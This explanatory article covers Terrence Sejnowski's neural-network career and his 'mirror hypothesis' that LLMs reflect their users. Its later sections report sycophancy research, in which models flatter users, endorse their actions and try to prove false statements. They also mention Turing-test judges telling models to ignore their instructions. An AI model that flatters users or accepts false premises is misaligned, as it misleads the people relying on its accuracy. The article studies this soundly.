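# Terrence Sejnowski on large language models as mirrors of their users

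## Terrence Sejnowski and the case for machines that learn

Terrence Sejnowski (born 1947) is an American computational neuroscientist who builds mathematical models of neurons and the circuits they form. He heads the Computational Neurobiology Laboratory at the Salk Institute in La Jolla, California. Since the early 1980s he has also worked on artificial neural networks, computer programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. Today's chatbots grew out of that research. In 2022 he suggested that the intelligence people notice in a chatbot may reflect their own, an idea he calls the mirror hypothesis.

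Sejnowski trained as a physicist. He started out in general relativity, where he told a Salk Institute interviewer that progress meant waiting for someone to detect gravitational waves, which took 40 years. Meanwhile he was taking biology classes. He wrote his 1978 doctoral thesis at Princeton on a model of interacting neurons, under the physicist John Hopfield, then retrained as an experimental neurobiologist at Harvard. He then took a post at Johns Hopkins University, where he did the work on learning that made his name. He is also president of the foundation behind NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference. Sejnowski (2020) reports in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* that the conference drew 600 people to its first meeting in 1987 and over 14,000 in 2019. In 2024 he shared the Brain Prize, worth 10 million Danish kroner, with Larry Abbott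 and Haim Sompolinsky. The citation, reproduced in the Salk Institute's *Salk Professor Terrence Sejnowski wins Brain Prize* (2024), credits him with helping to found computational neuroscience and preparing the way for brain-inspired AI.

### Rules or examples

When Sejnowski was a student, artificial intelligence mostly meant symbolic AI, in which a programmer worked out how a person would solve a problem and wrote the method as rules for handling symbols. This worked well for logic and board games but badly for vision. In the 2018 lecture *The Deep Learning Revolution*, Sejnowski told an old story that Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT won a grant for a robot that could play ping-pong, forgot to budget for the robot's vision, and gave the vision program to a graduate student as a summer project. When Sejnowski asked Minsky whether this was true, Minsky corrected him, saying the lab had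 given the project to undergraduates.

Sejnowski takes the story as a lesson about the limits of introspection. Seeing looks easy because it takes us no effort, but a programmer who relies on intuition to work out how it's done finds nothing to turn into code. "You cannot trust your intuition," he said in an interview for TechTalks' *What we learned from the deep learning revolution* (2023).

A neural network learns its task from examples instead of following written rules. Each unit adds up the signals it receives and sends out a signal. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit excites or inhibits the next. To train the network, the programmer feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

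The idea of machines that learn was as old as symbolic AI. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a single layer of weights leading to a unit that switches on when its total input passes a threshold. Rosenblatt proved that, given enough examples, his procedure would find weights that classified them correctly if such weights existed, but often they don't. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron can only tell apart categories that a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can divide, so it can't even detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. More layers would get around the limit, but Minsky and Papert doubted that anyone would ever find a way to train them.

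Sejnowski, who took a side in the dispute, says that opinion ended funding and jobs for a generation. In his 2020 article, he also blames the weak computers of the 1960s, which made programming more productive than learning.

His main argument for carrying on was that brains were the only proof that problems like vision and speech were solvable. He once asked Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, why the pioneers had ignored brains. Newell said that in 1956 not enough was known about them to help, which seems a fair answer. The existence of brains also didn't prove that a few hundred simplified neurons on a 1980s computer could see, and Sejnowski told TechTalks that the mathematicians who doubted it "had good reasons." Statisticians told the network researchers that models with so many adjustable weights would overfit, matching the training examples but failing on new ones. Experts in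 optimization told them that training would get stuck at a mediocre setting of the weights.

### The Boltzmann machine

In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985), David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Sejnowski took on the problem that Minsky and Papert had thought hopeless. Ackley and Hinton were computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University. The difficulty was with hidden units, the ones between input and output. Nobody can say what a hidden unit should be doing, so when the network gives a wrong answer, it isn't obvious which connection is at fault.

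Their solution came out of statistical physics. Each unit is on (1) or off (0), and the weight between two units works in both directions. Every overall pattern of ons and offs then has an energy,

$$E = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i \theta_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the state of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$, and $\theta_i$ is a threshold. A positive weight lowers the energy when both of its units are on, so low-energy patterns are the ones that fit the weights well. The units also behave randomly, up to a point. Unit $k$ switches on with probability

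$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta E_k / T}}$$

where $\Delta E_k$ is the energy saved by having the unit on and $T$ plays the part of temperature. The noise lets the network jump out of a poor arrangement that it would otherwise settle into. After running for a while it reaches an equilibrium, in which the frequency of a pattern depends on its energy in the way Ludwig Boltzmann described for particles in a gas.

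Learning takes two measurements. The experimenter first fixes the visible units (those that carry the inputs and outputs) to match real examples, and records how often each connected pair of units is on together. Call this $p_{ij}$. Then the experimenter lets the whole network run with nothing fixed and records the same quantity again, $p'_{ij}$. Each weight changes in proportion to the difference:

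$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(p_{ij} - p'_{ij})$$

$\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. If two units are active together more often when the network is given real data than when it runs on its own, the weight between them goes up. Each weight change requires surprisingly little information, since it depends only on the two units that the weight connects, yet together the changes bring the patterns the network produces on its own closer to the patterns in the data.

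Sejnowski loved the free-running phase because it looked like sleep. He told Smith in *Do Machines Dream?* that he and Hinton were "completely convinced we had figured out how the brain works." The 1985 paper is more cautious. It reports success on simple cases and describes the algorithm as very slow. It also rejects the idea that learning networks would make rule-based models unnecessary, since a large system may need to be described at both levels. Backpropagation, published around the same time, passes the error backward through the layers. It turned out to be much more efficient, and most people used it from then on. But the Boltzmann machine had shown that hidden units could learn.

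### NETtalk

Sejnowski's next demonstration was NETtalk, a network that turned spelling into speech sounds people could listen to. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) describe it in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. English was a suitable test because its spelling follows rules but also has exceptions. The "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have." DECtalk, a commercial system of the day, handled this symbolically, with pronunciation rules and a look-up table for common and irregular words.

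NETtalk had neither. It took in a window of seven letters and gave the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions had 29 units, one for every letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. Of the outputs, 21 stood for features of articulation, such as voicing or the place in the mouth where a sound forms, and the other five marked stress and syllable breaks. Training adjusted 18,629 numbers, one for each of the 18,320 connections and a threshold for each of the 309 units.

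When the program reads the "a" in "brave," its window holds a space, "b," "r," "a," "v," "e" and another space. Activity spreads through the hidden units to the outputs, and the program picks the speech sound whose code is closest to the result. Then the window moves one letter. After each word, backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The right half of the window is the same for the "a" in "have," so the weights must reach values that let an "h" on the left change the vowel. Nothing marks "have" as an exception, and the same weights produce both its vowel and the regular one in "brave."

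This mattered to Sejnowski because in a rule-based system every exception goes on a separate list, and human language is so untidy that the lists never stop growing. He and Rosenberg pointed out that translation, which researchers had traditionally approached with rules, also mixes regularities and exceptions. If one mechanism could handle both in spelling, it might do so elsewhere.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained networks on the 1,000 most common English words, which are also among the most irregular. With no hidden units, the network got 82% of the sounds right, roughly what a perceptron can manage. With 120 hidden units it reached 98%, and the extra 16 points came from the kind of layer that Minsky and Papert had doubted anyone could train. Without further training, the same network got 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words. Only about a twentieth of those words had been in the training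 set, so most of that score is generalization. After five passes through the dictionary, it reached 90%.

The network didn't have room to memorize the words. Damage experiments suggested that each weight needed only about four bits of precision, so a standard network held about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary took nearly 2,000,000. Sejnowski makes the same argument today about far larger networks when critics call them parrots. It's a good argument against wholesale memorization, though a network can still store some passages word for word.

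NETtalk was modest as a reading machine. At 90% accuracy per letter, it would pronounce a six-letter word correctly only a little more than half the time, assuming independent errors. It had no access to grammar, so it couldn't distinguish the present-tense pronunciation of "read" from the past-tense one. The experimenters chose the input and output codes by hand, including the articulation features, so the network didn't learn everything from the examples. Sejnowski and Rosenberg call it too simple to be a good model of how people learn to read, since children can already talk when they start.

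### The Deep Learning Revolution

In the 1980s, nobody knew how such networks would behave at a much larger size. Finding out took about 30 years, computers a million times faster and far more data. In Sejnowski's account, the turning point came in 2012 with ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs. Hand-built vision programs had been lowering the error rate by about half a percentage point a year. Hinton and two students cut the error by 20% with a network of many layers, the approach now called deep learning, and almost the whole field switched to it.

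Sejnowski offers a partial explanation for why the experts' objections had mostly failed. In a space with many dimensions, most of the places where training might stall have some direction that still reduces the error. Good solutions are also plentiful, which he describes as "a haystack of needles." When he wrote that in 2020, why large networks generalize as well as they do was still an open question.

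His book *The Deep Learning Revolution*, which MIT Press published in 2018, tells this history from the winning side. It describes its two themes as how human intelligence evolved and how artificial intelligence is evolving now. Sejnowski objects that the symbols in symbolic AI are too compressed. The word "chair" covers armchairs, stools and a seat cut into a cliff, and no tidy list of properties picks out all of them. Brains learn such categories through long experience of the world, and he concludes, in a passage that TechTalks quotes, that learning is "central to the development of general intelligence."

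The claim about learning has held up well, but the claim about brains is harder to judge. Backpropagation became the dominant method, and Sejnowski himself says it resembles the cortex less than the Boltzmann machine did. He also credits much of the success to faster computers and more data. The resemblance to brains may have done more to inspire researchers and keep them going than to make their methods work.

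### From NETtalk to ChatGPT

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word. The text needs no labels because the word that comes next is the right answer. Current LLMs use a design called the transformer, which calculates how relevant each word is to the others.

In *Are brains and AI converging?*, an excerpt from his 2024 book, Sejnowski argues that predicting the next word well forces a network to form internal models of grammar, word meanings, and cause and effect. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on the game Othello, then probed its internal activity and found a model of the game's rules. This is evidence for his argument, but Othello is a small, closed world, and extending the result to everything people write about requires a further inference.

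Sejnowski first became interested in the subject through GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, and LaMDA, which Google described in 2022. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about nine million times as many as NETtalk, and LaMDA had 137 billion. Both came before ChatGPT and are several generations old, so what he concluded from talking to them may not apply to current models.

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. Sejnowski uses the term "priming" when opening text sets how the model will answer whatever follows. *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (Sejnowski, 2022) describes one of his trials, in which he primed GPT-3 with "I am a neuroscientist," pasted in a technical abstract about synapses, and asked for a summary that a second-grader could follow. His co-authors were impressed, although the summary missed some subtleties. Priming changes the model's input without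 changing its weights.

In post-training, which follows the next-word stage, developers change the model's weights to shape its behavior, for instance to make it a polite and careful assistant. Google did this with LaMDA, partly to improve its safety and factual accuracy. Sejnowski compares post-training to the feedback that children get from parents and society about good and bad behavior. A chatbot's manner therefore has at least two sources, the developer's training and the user's prompt, and a conversation alone won't always show which is responsible for it.

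People have long judged talking machines by the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. The judge's own abilities aren't supposed to affect the result, but Sejnowski suspects that they do with LLMs.

He develops that thought in *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* (Sejnowski, 2024), which MIT Press published in October 2024 as a sequel to the 2018 book. The publisher's table of contents lists fourteen chapters in three parts. "Living with Large Language Models" covers interviews with the models, the power of the prompt, and what words like "intelligence" and "consciousness" mean. "Transformers" explains the mathematics and the hardware, and then discusses superintelligence and regulation. "Back to the Future" is about what AI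 could still take from nature.

Much of the book consists of conversations with language models. Learning and the Brain's *ChatGPT and the Future of AI*, a warm review for teachers, singles out these unedited dialogues as what makes the book distinctive and likens them to "miniature laboratories." The reviewer finds the tone curious and unalarmed, and approves of Sejnowski's advice to counter fluent falsehoods by making checking a daily habit. The laboratory comparison is generous, though, because an experimenter varies one thing and holds the rest constant, which rarely happens when one person chats with one model. This gap is awkward for Sejnowski, who hypothesizes that the answers depend on who is asking.

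## The mirror hypothesis and the evidence for and against it

The mirror hypothesis grew out of three conversations, two with LaMDA and one with GPT-3, that other people published in 2022. The interviewers reached incompatible views of what they had been talking to. Sejnowski reprinted excerpts from all three conversations in his paper and asked whether the disagreement might be due more to the interviewers than to the models.

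### Three interviews

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, gave LaMDA a story about three children in a playground. Lucy picks a dandelion and hands it to Mateo while glancing at Ramesh. Mateo crushes it, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. LaMDA suggested that Lucy might feel slighted. Agüera y Arcas then asked why Ramesh might be pleased if he had tried to play with Lucy earlier. LaMDA answered that Lucy was learning that Mateo might not always be a good playmate. This answer requires keeping track of what one child thinks another has learned about a third. Agüera y Arcas took it as a sign that LaMDA could model other minds, although his question helped by supplying Ramesh's motive.

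The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender tried to trip up GPT-3 with absurd questions. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. When they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless," meaning that it didn't know that it had no idea. He thought most people never notice this because they ask easy questions whose answers are already in public text.

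Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, concluded that LaMDA was sentient and should count as a person. Google suspended him after he made the claim to the Washington Post, and later fired him. In the published conversation, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA replied "Absolutely" and added that it was "in fact, a person."

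Sejnowski thinks that LaMDA and GPT-3 were reflecting their interviewers' beliefs and expectations. That's plausible, but the interviews are hard to compare. Hofstadter talked to a different model from the other two interviewers, and Google had given LaMDA extra training to make its replies sensible and specific, which could account for some of the difference in replies. Lemoine's transcript also marks several of his own questions as edited, including the one about sentience, which weakens it as evidence for a hypothesis about how wording affects the reply.

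In its 2023 press release, *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent*, the Salk Institute wrote that Sejnowski had tested both GPT-3 and LaMDA, but the LaMDA dialogues in his paper are all other people's. The institute also credited him with the example of the 18-hour Channel crossing, which belongs to Hofstadter and Bender.

### One added sentence

Sejnowski put some of Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3 again, keeping the model fixed and changing the prompt. His first prompt described a "highly intelligent question answering bot." GPT-3 correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona, but it also gave a record of 10 hours and 33 minutes for walking across the Channel, and 1978 as the year the Golden Gate Bridge was moved across Egypt for the second time. Sejnowski then added a sentence to the prompt telling GPT-3 to reply "Nonsense" to questions that were nonsense. GPT-3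 still answered Barcelona to the first question, but answered "Nonsense" to the other two.

Sejnowski concludes that Hofstadter's result may have revealed more about "naïve priming" than about the model. He seems right that Hofstadter underrated GPT-3. The added sentence doesn't mention the Channel or the bridge, so GPT-3 must have had some way to tell absurd questions from sensible ones. But this poses a problem for the mirror hypothesis, because the user asked GPT-3 to sort the questions without telling it which were absurd.

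In another trial, the prompt also asked for explanations. GPT-3 rejected the question of how many angels can fit on a pin because angels aren't physical and don't take up space. It also rejected "How tall is an ant?" because ants come in a variety of sizes. The prompt did cover questions with "no clear answer," so GPT-3 was arguably following instructions, but a sensible person would have given a rough range. Sejnowski presents the ant answer as an example of reasoning and doesn't discuss whether GPT-3 was wrong to reject the question. A proper trial would also need to measure how often the added instruction makes GPT-3 reject reasonable questions, and this one had too few questions to do that.

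### Personas and parrots

Sejnowski's explanation is that an LLM has no persona of its own but can take on any. Its training text comes from a huge variety of writers, and how a passage continues depends on what sort of passage it is. The prompt steers the model's internal activity into what he calls a "persona subspace," and the model generalizes from there. On this account, GPT-3 took a run of deadpan absurd questions as a game and played along. Sejnowski points out that we might assume the same of a person who gave those answers.

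Critics who call LLMs parrots have a simpler explanation, that the model recites pieces of its training text. Sejnowski replies that the weights don't have room for all that text, an argument he could already make about NETtalk. He also compares language to the board game Go, which has about $10^{170}$ possible positions. The program AlphaGo met roughly $10^{10}$ of them while practicing against itself and went on to beat the world champion, because the positions in real games have a structure that a network can learn. Sejnowski argues that sentences do too, and that a model that copes with new ones has to be "a very sophisticated parrot."

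This is a decent answer to the parrot objection, but it weakens the mirror hypothesis. If training has given the model structure that lets it respond sensibly to things nobody has written before, some of what impresses the user comes from the model rather than the user.

### The Reverse Turing Test

Sejnowski suggests that a conversation with an LLM tests the person's intelligence, because clever prompts bring out clever replies. He calls this the Reverse Turing Test, since in Turing's test a person judges a machine. He applies the idea to opinions as well: "If you have a passionate view, the LLM will deepen your view." He compares the model to the Mirror of Erised in the Harry Potter books, which shows people what they most desire but gives them neither knowledge nor truth.

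The name is easy to confuse with the "inverted" Turing test, which Stuart Watt proposed in 1996 in *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test*. Watt argued that people have an evolved faculty for reading other minds, and that it biases their judgment of whether a machine has a mind. He wanted to study that process by making the machine the judge. The machine passes if it draws the same distinctions a human judge would, so it should spot a machine that would fail the ordinary Turing test but be unable to tell a person from a machine that would pass.

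An early objection to Watt's test was that a program could easily cheat, a problem *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) tries to avoid. There is now some evidence that judging doesn't take much intelligence. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) found that simple AI judges were better than human judges at telling human answers from AI ones. They correctly list Watt's test and Sejnowski's as separate proposals.

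In Sejnowski's version of the reverse Turing test, people read the model's replies and draw conclusions about whoever wrote the prompts. The Salk Institute press office blurred this by writing that the chatbot "must determine how well the interviewer exhibits human intelligence," which makes the model the judge. An LLM may well infer a user's level to predict a suitable reply, but it doesn't issue a judgment of the user.

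### How much comes from the user

The mirror hypothesis contains three claims. The first is that models echo their users' beliefs, as LaMDA seems to have done with Lemoine. The second is that better prompts get better answers, as the "Nonsense" trials suggest. The third and strongest is that the apparent intelligence is only the user's. Sejnowski raises this as a possibility in his 2022 paper, using the word "may", but in *Brains and AI*, an undated set of lecture slides, he writes without qualification that "LLMs mirror the intelligence of the interviewer."

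Hofstadter's exchange with GPT-3 is a problem for the bold claim that the model mirrors its user's intelligence. He is highly intelligent by any ordinary standard, so if GPT-3 had mirrored his intelligence, it would have objected when he asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast. Instead, it answered that they eat toast. GPT-3 mirrored the premises of his questions, that eggs eat breakfast and that people walk across the Channel.

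Hofstadter wrote his prompts as traps, and they worked. Sejnowski could reply that the prompts are what matter and that Hofstadter's were naive. But if we call a clever trap a poor prompt only because it got a poor answer, no conversation could ever count as evidence against the hypothesis.

Sejnowski's own experience also counts against the mirror hypothesis. After GPT-3 summarized his paper's abstract for a second-grader, he wrote that the result was much better "than I could have written," while insisting that he was a lot smarter than GPT-3. If GPT-3 only mirrored its user, it shouldn't have been able to write a better summary than he could.

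Sejnowski later qualified this view. In UC San Diego's *The Brains Behind Today’s AI Revolution*, an interview from around the time of his 2024 book, he says ChatGPT answers "dumb questions with dumb answers," but mirrors your intelligence only "if you don't tell GPT what persona you want it to take." This is a large concession, because if a beginner can get an expert's answer by asking for an expert, the expertise in the answer isn't the beginner's.

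### The test Sejnowski proposed

Sejnowski suggested testing the mirror hypothesis by having human raters score the intelligence of each interviewer and of the model that the interviewer talked to. The hypothesis predicts that the two scores will be highly correlated.

Different raters would have to score the two sides of the conversation, because someone who reads a whole transcript may let a witty question raise their opinion of the answer, or the other way around. The result would also depend on whether they score the person or the prompts. Judged on his questions alone, Hofstadter might look silly, and his case would then fit the hypothesis.

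Even a well-run version wouldn't settle the matter, because a correlation doesn't reveal how much of the model's score comes from the user. Suppose that a weak user and a strong user each talk to an old model and a new one, and raters score the models out of 100. These numbers are invented:

| | Weak user | Strong user |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 60 |
| New model | 80 | 85 |

Within each model the stronger user gets the higher score, as the hypothesis predicts. An experimenter who tested only the old model would see the score double and might conclude that the hypothesis was confirmed. But the weak user with the new model scores 20 points higher than the strong user with the old one. On average, switching from the weak user to the strong one raises the score by 17.5 points, while switching from the old model to the new one raises it by 37.5. If the intelligence were only the user's,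 each user would score the same with both models. The test therefore needs at least two models, with the same people talking to both.

### Same model, different prompt

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much cleaner experiment on what a prompt can do. Each judge spent up to five minutes messaging a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Students played some of the 1,023 games, and paid online participants played the rest. The experimenters gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B one of two prompts. The plain prompt informed the model that it was in a Turing test and instructed it to convince the judge it was human. The persona prompt added a character, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses some slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a period.

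Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over the real person 73% of the time when it had the persona and 36% of the time when it didn't. The figures for LLaMa were 56% and 38%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

The prompt added 37 points for one model and 18 for the other, while the gap between the two models was never more than 17. This strongly supports the claim that prompts matter, but it supports the mirror hypothesis much less, because the experimenters wrote the persona without input from the judges. For example, the online participants were 39 on average, but the persona they talked to was a teenager.

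The experiment also measured how human the models seemed rather than how intelligent they seemed. The persona prompt told the model not to pretend to have wide knowledge, and judges who identified a witness as human because it didn't know something tended to be right. Jones and Bergen consider whether the credit for passing belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, and call this "a distinction without a difference." The distinction may not matter for Turing's purposes, but it is central to Sejnowski's hypothesis.

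*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version, adds a replication with 15-minute conversations. GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, both with the persona prompt, so the replication doesn't show how much GPT-5's result depended on the prompt. In the original games, judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or told the model to ignore its instructions. Hofstadter's method still seems to work, though the judges who used these approaches may simply have been better at the task.

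### Agreement with the user

Measurements of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, are good evidence that models echo their users' beliefs. In the 2025 paper *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human respondents did.

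*BrokenMath*, a benchmark that Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev published the same year, comes closer to Hofstadter's trick. They altered competition problems so that the statement to be proved was false, then recorded whether models tried to prove it. GPT-5 did best, but it still tried to prove the false statement 29% of the time. That's a lot for a strong model, though a pure mirror would have done so every time.

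### The default persona

Sejnowski's remark that LLMs have no persona of their own fits current models less well than it fitted GPT-3, because post-training now gives them one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 characters, recorded the average internal activity for each, and found the direction along which these averages differed most. In all three models, fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, and roles such as reviewer and consultant were at the other. The models' activity during ordinary behavior was almost at the consultant end.

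This partly supports Sejnowski. There seems to be a space of personas, and Lu and colleagues found nearly the same directions in it before post-training, in the one model where they could check. But a current model starts from a particular place in that space regardless of who is asking. Coding and how-to questions kept the models there.

Lu and colleagues also found that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature tended to pull it away, and Lemoine's interview consisted largely of such questions. But a model that leaves its default doesn't necessarily become more like the user. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity far enough from the assistant end, the models often took on a mystical, theatrical style.

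### Answers the user couldn't supply

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of the bold claim, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a conversation. Suppose a user gives a model a conjecture nobody has proved and gets back a correct proof.

The user could have supplied the conjecture and perhaps some advice, but not the proof, because nobody had one. The bold claim does not allow for such a case.

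A defender of the mirror hypothesis could say that the model was reflecting all the mathematicians whose work it had trained on. This is partly right, but human mathematicians also learn from other people's work. It also changes the hypothesis, because it no longer matters who is asking. Sejnowski may not need this defense, since he credits AlphaGo with discovering moves "outside human experience" in the same paper that introduced the mirror.

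## How Sejnowski compares transformers with brains

Sejnowski devotes only part of his 2022 paper to the mirror hypothesis. In much of the rest, he compares how LLMs and brains work and lists the features of brains that he thinks engineers should imitate next.

### Two loops

A transformer produces one word at a time. The program adds each new word to the text and runs the network again, so a 100-word reply takes roughly 100 runs.

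This reminds Sejnowski of a loop between the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and the basal ganglia, deep structures that help select and learn sequences of actions. The motor cortex sends signals to the basal ganglia, which send signals back through a relay called the thalamus to help select the next movement. Speaking is a sequence of movements, so the loop could produce a sentence word by word. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, has a similar loop, which Sejnowski credits with producing sequences of thoughts.

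With practice, the basal ganglia can run a sequence such as a tennis serve automatically, and the cortex steps in only when something unusual happens. Sejnowski thinks evolution reused these loops for language, since a few hundred thousand years wasn't long enough to build entirely new brain structures.

The resemblance is fairly loose. Recurrent networks, which transformers replaced, also fed each word they produced back in as input, so this outer loop can't explain why transformers work better. The basal ganglia learn how valuable an action is likely to be, while a model trained only to predict the next word learns how likely each word is.

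### Self-attention

Self-attention, the step that relates each word to the others, matters much more to transformers. *Transformers and Cortical Waves* (Muller, Churchland and Sejnowski, 2024) illustrates the need for it with the sentence "The cat crossed the street because it was hot." "It" could refer to the cat, the street or the weather. A French translator has to work out whether "it" means the street, because "il" can be used for the cat or the weather but not the street.

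For each word, the network uses its learned weights to calculate three lists of numbers. The query represents what would help to interpret the word, the key represents what the word has to offer the others, and the value is the information it passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into the tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

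Multiplying $Q$ by $K$ gives a score for every pair of words. The score is high when the query of one word matches the key of the other. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query, keeps the scores from getting too large. The softmax function turns each word's scores into shares that add up to 1, and the network uses these shares to take a weighted average of the values.

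Suppose that "it" scores 1 with "cat," 0 with "street" and 2 with "hot," and ignore the other words. Softmax turns these invented scores into shares of 24%, 9% and 67%, so the network's new representation of "it" draws mostly on "hot." A transformer does many such calculations side by side, with different weights, and repeats the process in layer after layer. (In a chatbot, each word can draw only on itself and earlier words.)

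Sejnowski suggests that the basal ganglia could do a job similar to self-attention in transformers, because they receive signals from many areas of the cortex, which gives them a broad context for choosing what comes next. This is conjecture. In his 2024 book, he writes only that they "could be acting like" self-attention, and he poses the idea as a question on a lecture slide. Receiving signals from many areas is also very different from comparing every pair of signals, as self-attention does.

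*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, explains a further difficulty. Most operations in a neural network multiply a signal by a stored weight, much as a synapse, the junction between two neurons, strengthens or weakens a signal passing through it. Self-attention instead multiplies queries by keys, which both come from the current text, and this would be awkward to do with neurons.

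### Learning from the next prediction

Sejnowski's comparison is on firmer ground with temporal difference learning, a method that learns to predict future reward by correcting each prediction with the next one. The error at each step is

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the predicted value of the current situation, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward on the next step, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the predicted value of the next situation. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

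Suppose a game-playing program values its position at 0.5. It makes a move, gets no immediate reward, and values the new position at 0.8. With a discount of 0.9, the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.22$. The old position was better than estimated, so the program raises its estimate by a fraction of the error. If that fraction is a tenth, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.522. Over many games, the value of winning spreads back from the final moves to the early ones that made the win possible.

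In 1996 Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Sejnowski proposed that dopamine-releasing neurons signal this error. If so, the neurons should fire more after an unexpected reward, at their usual rate after a fully predicted one, and less when an expected reward doesn't come. Wolfram Schultz's recordings from monkeys had shown this pattern. This is the best-supported part of Sejnowski's comparison, though he goes too far in calling temporal difference learning "the reward system used by real brains." Dopamine also affects movement, and a match between a signal and an equation doesn't show how the brain calculates the signal.

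Gerald Tesauro at IBM, who had earlier worked on backgammon with Sejnowski, combined temporal difference learning with a neural network to make TD-Gammon. The program played against itself until it reached world-champion level. Sejnowski presented it at a 2006 meeting for the 50th anniversary of AI, where Minsky dismissed it as a mere game.

Sejnowski says that AlphaGo used the same learning algorithms with a billion times more computing power when it beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017. The algorithms were not quite the same. AlphaGo did learn to estimate the value of positions, but DeepMind trained those estimates on the final results of games, instead of using each prediction to correct the one before it. AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations before choosing a move. Still, both programs support his broader claim that a machine can learn good strategies from reward without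 anyone writing them down.

He also sees a similarity between temporal difference learning and the training of LLMs, since both make one small prediction after another. He wonders whether intelligence could come from doing this continually. However, LLM training corrects each prediction using the word that actually came next, while temporal difference learning mostly corrects one prediction using another.

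### How much cortex is GPT-3?

Sejnowski also compares LLMs and brains by size. He estimates that an LLM with hundreds of billions of weights has about as many weights as there are synapses under a square centimeter of cortex. GPT-3, with 175 billion, would be the equivalent of one square centimeter. The human cortex has an area of about 1,200 square centimeters, which gives

$$1{,}200 \times 1.75 \times 10^{11} \approx 2 \times 10^{14}$$

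synapses in all. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* gives a round figure of 100 trillion connections, or $10^{14}$, for the brain, so the estimate seems to be in the right range. Sejnowski expects computers to reach the estimated computing power of the brain in the "not-too-distant future" if their growth continues.

But a weight and a synapse aren't equivalent. A weight normally stays the same after training, and a computer can apply it to every word in a text. A synapse sits between two particular cells, and its strength can change for a fraction of a second or for years. Slow-acting chemicals called neuromodulators can also change how whole circuits behave. Neurons are also more complicated than the units in a model. Quanta Magazine reports that it takes an artificial network of five to eight layers to match the complexity of one neuron.

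Parameter count is a poor guide to ability. GPT-3 could summarize a neuroscience abstract for a second-grader, which nobody would expect a square centimeter of cortex to do.

### Seven missing pieces

Sejnowski doesn't think size alone would give LLMs what he calls artificial general autonomy, meaning the ability to sustain themselves and pursue goals in the world. In 2022 he listed seven things that brains had and LLMs lacked. Some of these gaps have since narrowed a great deal, but the physical ones have narrowed less. In a February 2026 lecture at Stanford, *Using Embodied Agents to Reverse-Engineer Natural Intelligence*, Nayebi still listed adaptive motor control and lifelong learning among the things that animals do and engineers had yet to build successfully into AI agents.

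| Missing in 2022 | What brains have | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Reward learning in the basal ganglia | Agents pursue goals through long tasks, but people usually set the goals |
| Long-term memory | The hippocampus, which helps store new experiences | Assistants save notes and reread them, but their weights usually stay fixed during use |
| Continuity in long dialogues | Chemical changes that outlast a burst of activity | Much better, and models can take in whole books at once |
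| Sensory experience | Senses that develop along with language | Models handle images, sound and video, but learn mostly from recordings |
| A body | Flexible control of many joints and muscles | Models can direct robots, but Nayebi counts adaptive motor control as unsolved |
| Independence from curated data and programmers | Systems for surviving in an uncertain world | Models write code and training data, but people still direct their development |
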